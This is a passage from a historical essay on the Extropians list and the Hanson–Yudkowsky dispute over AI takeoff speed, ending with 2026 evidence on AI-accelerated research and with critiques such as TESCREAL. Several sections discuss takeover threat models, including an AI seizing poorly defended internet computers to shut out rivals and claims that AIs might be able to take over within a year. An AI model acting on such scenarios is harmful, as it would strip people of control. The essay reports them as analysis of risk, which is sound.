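With r = 1, this gives Yudkowsky's four years. With r = 1.5, the doublings take 24 months, 18 months, 13.5 months and so on, for a total of eight years. With r = 2, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. Above 2, the doublings get slower, a possibility Hanson had raised in 1996. If adding researchers has only kept the doubling time steady, then r is greater than 1. A value between 1 and 2 delays the explosion but does not prevent it, and Hanson's evidence did not show that r was 2 or more.

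Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and did not think it described a plausible situation. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His actual forecast was bolder. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman AI running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

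Hanson didn't rule out explosive growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had worked out what it would require. In his model, s is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, and i is the share of an investment's benefits that goes to the investor. The rate at which people discount the future is p, and n is population growth. With a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, his equations combine to give the growth of consumption per person:

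g = (sp − in) / (i − s)

His figures for 1995 were s = 34 per cent, p = 3 per cent and n = 1.4 per cent, and he assumed that i was 50 per cent. These values give growth of 2 per cent a year. As s approaches i, the bottom of the fraction shrinks and growth rises sharply. An s of 49 per cent gives growth of 77 per cent a year, but this requires the worst project that anyone in the world funds to return about 160 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent in 1995.

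Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this quickly. Production needs many inputs, and the one that improves most slowly holds back the rest. Even if generating electricity became free, it would make little difference at first, because most of what people pay for is delivery. He thought all new technologies together might bring the economy to its fast mode in about 150 years.

### The 2008 debate

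Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on Overcoming Bias in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson began by asking readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. In his scenario, a company called UberTool has found a set of tools that can improve one another, and it plans to keep the main improvements to itself until it can burst out and "take over the world". Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

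Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea, a head start and skilled people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He had made the same point about small improvements in 1998, but now he had a historical example to support it.

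Yudkowsky's reply came from 1998 as well. In a comment on 16 November he proposed "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. It is the old distinction between A improved by B and C improved by C: Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not redesign their brains. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he did not see why AIs should build on their early gains any better than teams of people with tools. They also went back to the dispute about evidence, with Hanson posting *Abstraction, Not Analogy* and Yudkowsky answering with *Whence Your Abstractions?*

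The new question was how far ahead the winner would finish. In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life because information leaked much more easily by then, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

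Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors and added several. Projects with different values would be less willing to share than Engelbart was with his fellow scientists, and an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could then keep other AIs off them. Sandberg had asked a version of this question in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology on its own was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy.

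The size of the lead mattered more in 2008 because Yudkowsky had come to believe that AI was dangerous by default. If one AI can get far ahead of everyone else, the future depends on its goals. But if thousands of firms and AIs advance together, the laws and markets that now restrain firms may also restrain some of the AIs.

The two men debated again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed making the disagreement precise by having each side write down its curve of returns on investment and say which curves it thinks history has ruled out. Hanson had asked for something like this in 1998, and the number r in the doubling example is a crude version of it. When the debate came out as a free e-book, a writer posting on the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralised, but was surprised that he found superintelligence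 plausible at all.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff speed, since even many people who aren't very worried about AI now expect it to reach human level soon. She proposes measuring takeoff by how much progress the world makes in physical technology each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. Hanson had asked for roughly this kind of measure.

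Yudkowsky's view has clearly held up better on one point from 1998. He counted neural networks among the big wins and dismissed Cyc, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. But they get their ability from training on an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson can still argue that competence takes a great many small pieces of knowledge, even if nobody has to enter them by hand.

The best evidence on feedback comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data that outsiders seldom see. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models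 About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and its tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

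This favours Yudkowsky on whether the feedback loop exists, since AI is speeding up AI research and the exhaustion of easy improvements has not yet cancelled the gain. But the acceleration is closer to what Hanson expected. In September 1996 he predicted that AIs would raise the growth rate without "a flash of super-accelerating growth", and METR measured a higher rate. Yudkowsky had said that progress would be either easy or very hard, and a doubling of speed, with people and AIs working side by side, is neither. Yudkowsky could answer that current systems are still below the Transcend Point, where his model allows slow progress with human help.

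A single speed-up cannot decide between them, because it doesn't show whether each round of improvement will bring the next one sooner. The measurement is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that many of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work.

The same assessment is ambiguous about whether one project can leave the rest behind. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, which would favour Yudkowsky. But Bot Mutiny reports two other possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could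 accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its secrets give it an advantage and that competitors are close enough to use them. Hanson's "info leaks" are still possible, and Anthropic is trying to prevent them.

Income, the measure Hanson proposed in 1998, has grown very fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. The curve resembles Yudkowsky's, but Todd attributes its acceleration to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company accelerates. These companies also sell their models to the public, whereas UberTool meant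 to keep its best tools to itself. That favours Hanson for now, although a company could stop selling its best models once they became more valuable to it as researchers.

Forecasts offer a rougher check. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At the slower pace, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everybody except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress.

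Both results support the expectation of rapid progress and suggest that Hanson's century and a half is far too long. They do not test a hard takeoff, because they cover a period in which people still did much of the research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR's assessment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

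## What historians, participants and critics say the list caused

Jon Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, makes the largest claim for the list. He starts with Yudkowsky, a "teenage supergenius" who joined it in the nineties. He traces the AI risk movement, several cults, Bitcoin and effective altruism (which tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good) back to that "odd seed". Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, collected the series' seven chapters and added updates, including one on the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had planned to give effective altruists a fortune. His account is unflattering, and in the last chapter, "The Inferno of the Nerds", he asks whether people should worry more about other AI risks.

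Tabarrok came to a similar view by reading the archive. In *A double feature on the Extropians* he writes that he was "constantly surprised" by how much of the current argument about AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996. A former administrator of the list goes further in *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), arguing that Bitcoin, prediction markets, the rationalist movement around LessWrong and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) came from "lineage not coincidence" and all express assumptions that list members shared.

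The claim of descent from the list is strongest for individuals. Bostrom developed an argument on the list that he later published, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were still having their 1998 argument in 2008. The claim is much weaker for effective altruism. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, traces that movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone willing to ruin a coat to save a drowning child should spend as much to save a child far away. Toby Ord read this, looked for the most cost-effective charities, and in 2009 met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him found a charity whose members give away a tenth of their income. None of this depended on the Extropians, although Ord did work at Bostrom's institute and the movement later turned towards the long-term future. Ough says that this turn owed as much to Parfit and the economist John Broome as to Bostrom,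 the only one of the three who came from the list.

The list's influence on Bitcoin is hard to isolate because the same people belonged to more than one group. Tabarrok points out that Finney, Dai and Nick Szabo, the three most likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, were all Extropians. They were also cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to use cryptography to protect privacy, and digital cash was one of that group's main subjects. Their presence on the Extropians list doesn't show which group mattered more, or whether either did.

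Shared membership also does not show influence by itself. People joined the list because they already cared about future technology, and many had read the same books. Two members who later agreed may have persuaded each other, or they may have joined because they agreed. Showing influence would require a post containing the idea, a reader who saw it, and some sign that the reader's later work would have been different otherwise, which is the hardest part to find. In his own recollections, Yudkowsky credits a donor and an unfinished story with changing his mind about AI.

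Even the participants can't always say who originated an idea. The best-known illustration of AI risk is a machine told to make paperclips, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Ough credits it to Bostrom, but Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online discussion in January 2026 in which Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have originated it himself. Bostrom's park bench example from September 1998 is nearly the same, and I. J. Good had sketched a superintelligent machine pursuing a pointless goal in 1970.

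### Older versions of the same ideas

Good's sketch appears in a timeline that Muehlhauser added in 2012 to his history of AI risk. The timeline begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler worried that machines would replace humans as the dominant power on Earth and recommended giving up machines. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines built to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The story resembles the nightmare that Yudkowsky described to Bostrom in 1998.

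Both of Yudkowsky's main arguments from that December are in the timeline too. Good suggested in 1982 that people might have to build a superintelligence before asking it to solve the problems of ethics. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI threatens human existence but that we may need to hurry towards it anyway, because it could protect us from other dangers. The objection about wording goes back further, to 1974, when the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi wrote that robots would be perfectly safe only if their makers knew exactly what people want, now and in every future situation.

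Academic histories can leave the list out altogether. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) goes from Turing and Good to Vinge's 1993 essay, then to the Singularity Institute and Bostrom, skipping the list's busiest years. Thomas Moynihan takes the longest view, describing a change in thinking that was mostly complete before computers existed. In *X-Risk* (2020), he argues that human extinction became thinkable only in the last few centuries, as people stopped assuming that the universe would preserve or replace whatever was valuable in it. He distinguishes extinction, which would leave nobody for whom anything had meaning, from a religious apocalypse, which gives history its meaning.

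These histories disprove any claim that the Extropians invented the fear of AI, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the list passed it on. An early statement has no effect if nobody reads it, and Yudkowsky could have thought of Good's 1982 suggestion for himself. Muehlhauser, who ends his timeline in 1993, credits list members with proposing many important new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed. On the list, Yudkowsky got an objection from Bostrom the next morning, whereas Good and Moravec could wait years for one in print.

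### From expansion to catastrophe

The historian Apolline Taillandier focuses more on how transhumanist hopes changed. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, whose title begins with the first of More's principles, she describes three visions of the posthuman future. The libertarian vision is of revolutionary change, and the liberal one is of gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement. The third is conservative in the literal sense, because its aim is to preserve intelligence and civilisation by reducing existential risk.

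Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds a different idea of who makes history behind each of three posthuman futures. In the first, individuals make history because they are free to remake themselves with technology. In the second, the market does, by using knowledge that no single person has. In the third, people add up everyone's long-term interests and act on the total. More's "spontaneous order" fits the second idea, and Bostrom's work on existential risk fits the third. Taillandier's reading helps explain how people who shared a mailing list and a hope of becoming posthuman could end up wanting opposite policies. It relies on what transhumanists wrote, mostly in America since the 1960s, so it is better evidence that their ideas changed than of why they changed.

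Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, proposes in a working paper on effective altruism that the movement's promoters replaced transhumanist optimism with talk of safety to win influence over policy and research, while still calling for the same technologies. Sandberg lends this some support by admitting that the Oxford institute used a grant on human enhancement partly as cover for other work. But it's a poor explanation of where the worry came from. Bostrom warned other Extropians about wicked superintelligences in 1998, when he had no institute to fund. Yudkowsky gave up the plan for which he had founded his own institute when he changed his mind.

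Many transhumanists never made the change. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010, recalls in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that he heard mostly about life extension. The idea that the worst thing about extinction would be humanity's lost potential seems to him "a bizarre iteration of transhumanism". *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as "distinctly schismatic", with Bostrom and Kurzweil contradicting More's core tenets. "Transformation" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because only some members changed their minds.

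### More and the accelerationists

Max More is the best test of the descent claim, because he led the movement and knew the same arguments as Yudkowsky. Both men took part in the January 2026 discussion with Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. "We've known each other for decades," said Vita-More. "We're not aligned." According to Mindplex, whose writer belongs to the pro-AI camp, Yudkowsky again warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, and said that he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More stressed the risk of not using AGI, arguing that ageing is already killing everyone alive and AGI could help stop it. Other speakers preferred many imperfect layers of protection to the perfect one Yudkowsky demanded.

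More, like Bostrom in December 1998, holds that people now alive should get the chance to see the new world, but Bostrom thought this could justify delay. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8 billion, or 0.75 per cent. If AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. That would still be worth it for them as a group if it lowered the chance of AI killing everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. To reject the delay on these terms, More has to think that a year of extra work would lower that chance by less than that. He may well think so, since in 1998 he expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity, and the essays on his site *Extropic Thoughts* include "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", both from 2025.

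Being on the list, even as a central member, was not enough to make a person afraid of AI. This does not show whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom would have reached their views without the list.

People who want AI to go faster also trace their views to the list. Mindplex's writer calls it "the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism", says that he is "unapologetically" in favour of AI, and points out that Yudkowsky was once among the enthusiasts. Guillaume Verdon, who helped to start the "effective accelerationism" movement, named his chip company Extropic, although a name is weak evidence of a link to the list. The accelerationists have a fair case, since they are closer to More's original principles than Yudkowsky now is. If the list gets credit for the campaign to stop superintelligence, it also deserves credit for some of the enthusiasm for building it.

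### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think both sides hold the same ideology. In 2023 they coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for it. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands the acronym as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Its abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.

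In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that Extropianism is mostly defunct but merged into later movements, which inherited its commitment to perpetual progress and self-transformation. The same people shaped several of these movements, and their communities always overlapped. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI very unlikely to cause disaster, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres argues that Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about the danger but both hope for a posthuman civilisation spread among the stars. Torres made the same point in 2025 about Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that the two men would also count never building superintelligence as a catastrophe.

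There is good evidence for parts of this. In an essay quoted in *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, More looked forward to parents deciding the genetic constitution of their children, with no authoritarian government involved. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics". The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Goertzel, a former Extropian, found the ideology obvious. In *The Extropian Creed* he describes More's philosophy as roughly Ayn Rand's individualism combined with Nietzsche and held together by future technology.

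The weakest step in the TESCREAL argument is the one from shared history to shared belief. Torres counts anyone "linked to" more than one of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList. That includes Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but it doesn't show that the Extropians influenced either of them. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both take voting and free speech for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who believe one of these ideas as if they believed all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. There is an early example of such a mix of views in *Superlative Summary* (2007), on a blog critical of transhumanism, where a correspondent says he doesn't share the libertarian or Extropian ideologies but finds Bostrom's case for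 reducing existential risk convincing.

The origins of these ideas matter more for some claims than for others. Whether a superintelligence would do what its makers want doesn't depend on who first asked. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and deciding what counts as a loss requires some idea of what that potential is. Bostrom's idea of it came from transhumanism. Gebru and Torres therefore have a stronger case when they question that part of the definition than when they attribute the fear of extinction to transhumanism.

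Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) overlaps with their critique but relies less on tracing where the ideas came from. Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that the futures technology billionaires promise, including superintelligent machines and colonies on Mars, are implausible and serve to excuse the power these men have now. His objections to the Mars plans would hold even if the Extropians had never existed. His doubts about superintelligence need to be weighed against the progress of AI since he wrote.

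### Bostrom's 1996 email

Critics of this ideology often cite an email that Bostrom, then twenty-three, sent to the list in 1996 in a thread about offensive ways of communicating. Ough reports that Bostrom praised an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking and said that a repugnant statement appealed to him more, provided it was correct. As an example, he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people and said he thought this was true. He then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the sentence.

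Torres found the email, and Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the archive. Bostrom published the email himself in *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023. He wrote that he completely repudiated it, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed some differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, and left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute. In August 2023 Oxford told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

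Many readers were not satisfied with Bostrom's apology. One effective altruist wrote in a post on *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that it read like damage control, and as if Bostrom might still hold the email's views to some degree. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who thought the main problem was the underlying worldview rather than the style. The criticism is fair on one point, because Bostrom is unequivocal about the slur but says only that the email misrepresented him, and never plainly states that its claim about race was false.

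The email shows that a regular contributor could offer a racist claim on the list as a model of honest speech, but not how many members agreed with it. Bostrom remembers an unmoderated forum with a lot of "outright offensive stuff". The taste he described for conclusions that repel other people may have helped members take superintelligence seriously before almost anyone else did, but it is a bad way to tell true ideas from false ones.

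Bostrom's argument about whether an AI's intelligence would make it good doesn't depend on differences between groups of people, so the email has no bearing on that question. Critics have better evidence in his published work. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* mentions his concern about "dysgenic pressures", and Torres quotes the passage where Bostrom lists among the existential risks the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until the species becomes "less brainy but more fertile". That is a claim about which humans the future needs, and he made it in the literature that introduced existential risk to philosophers.
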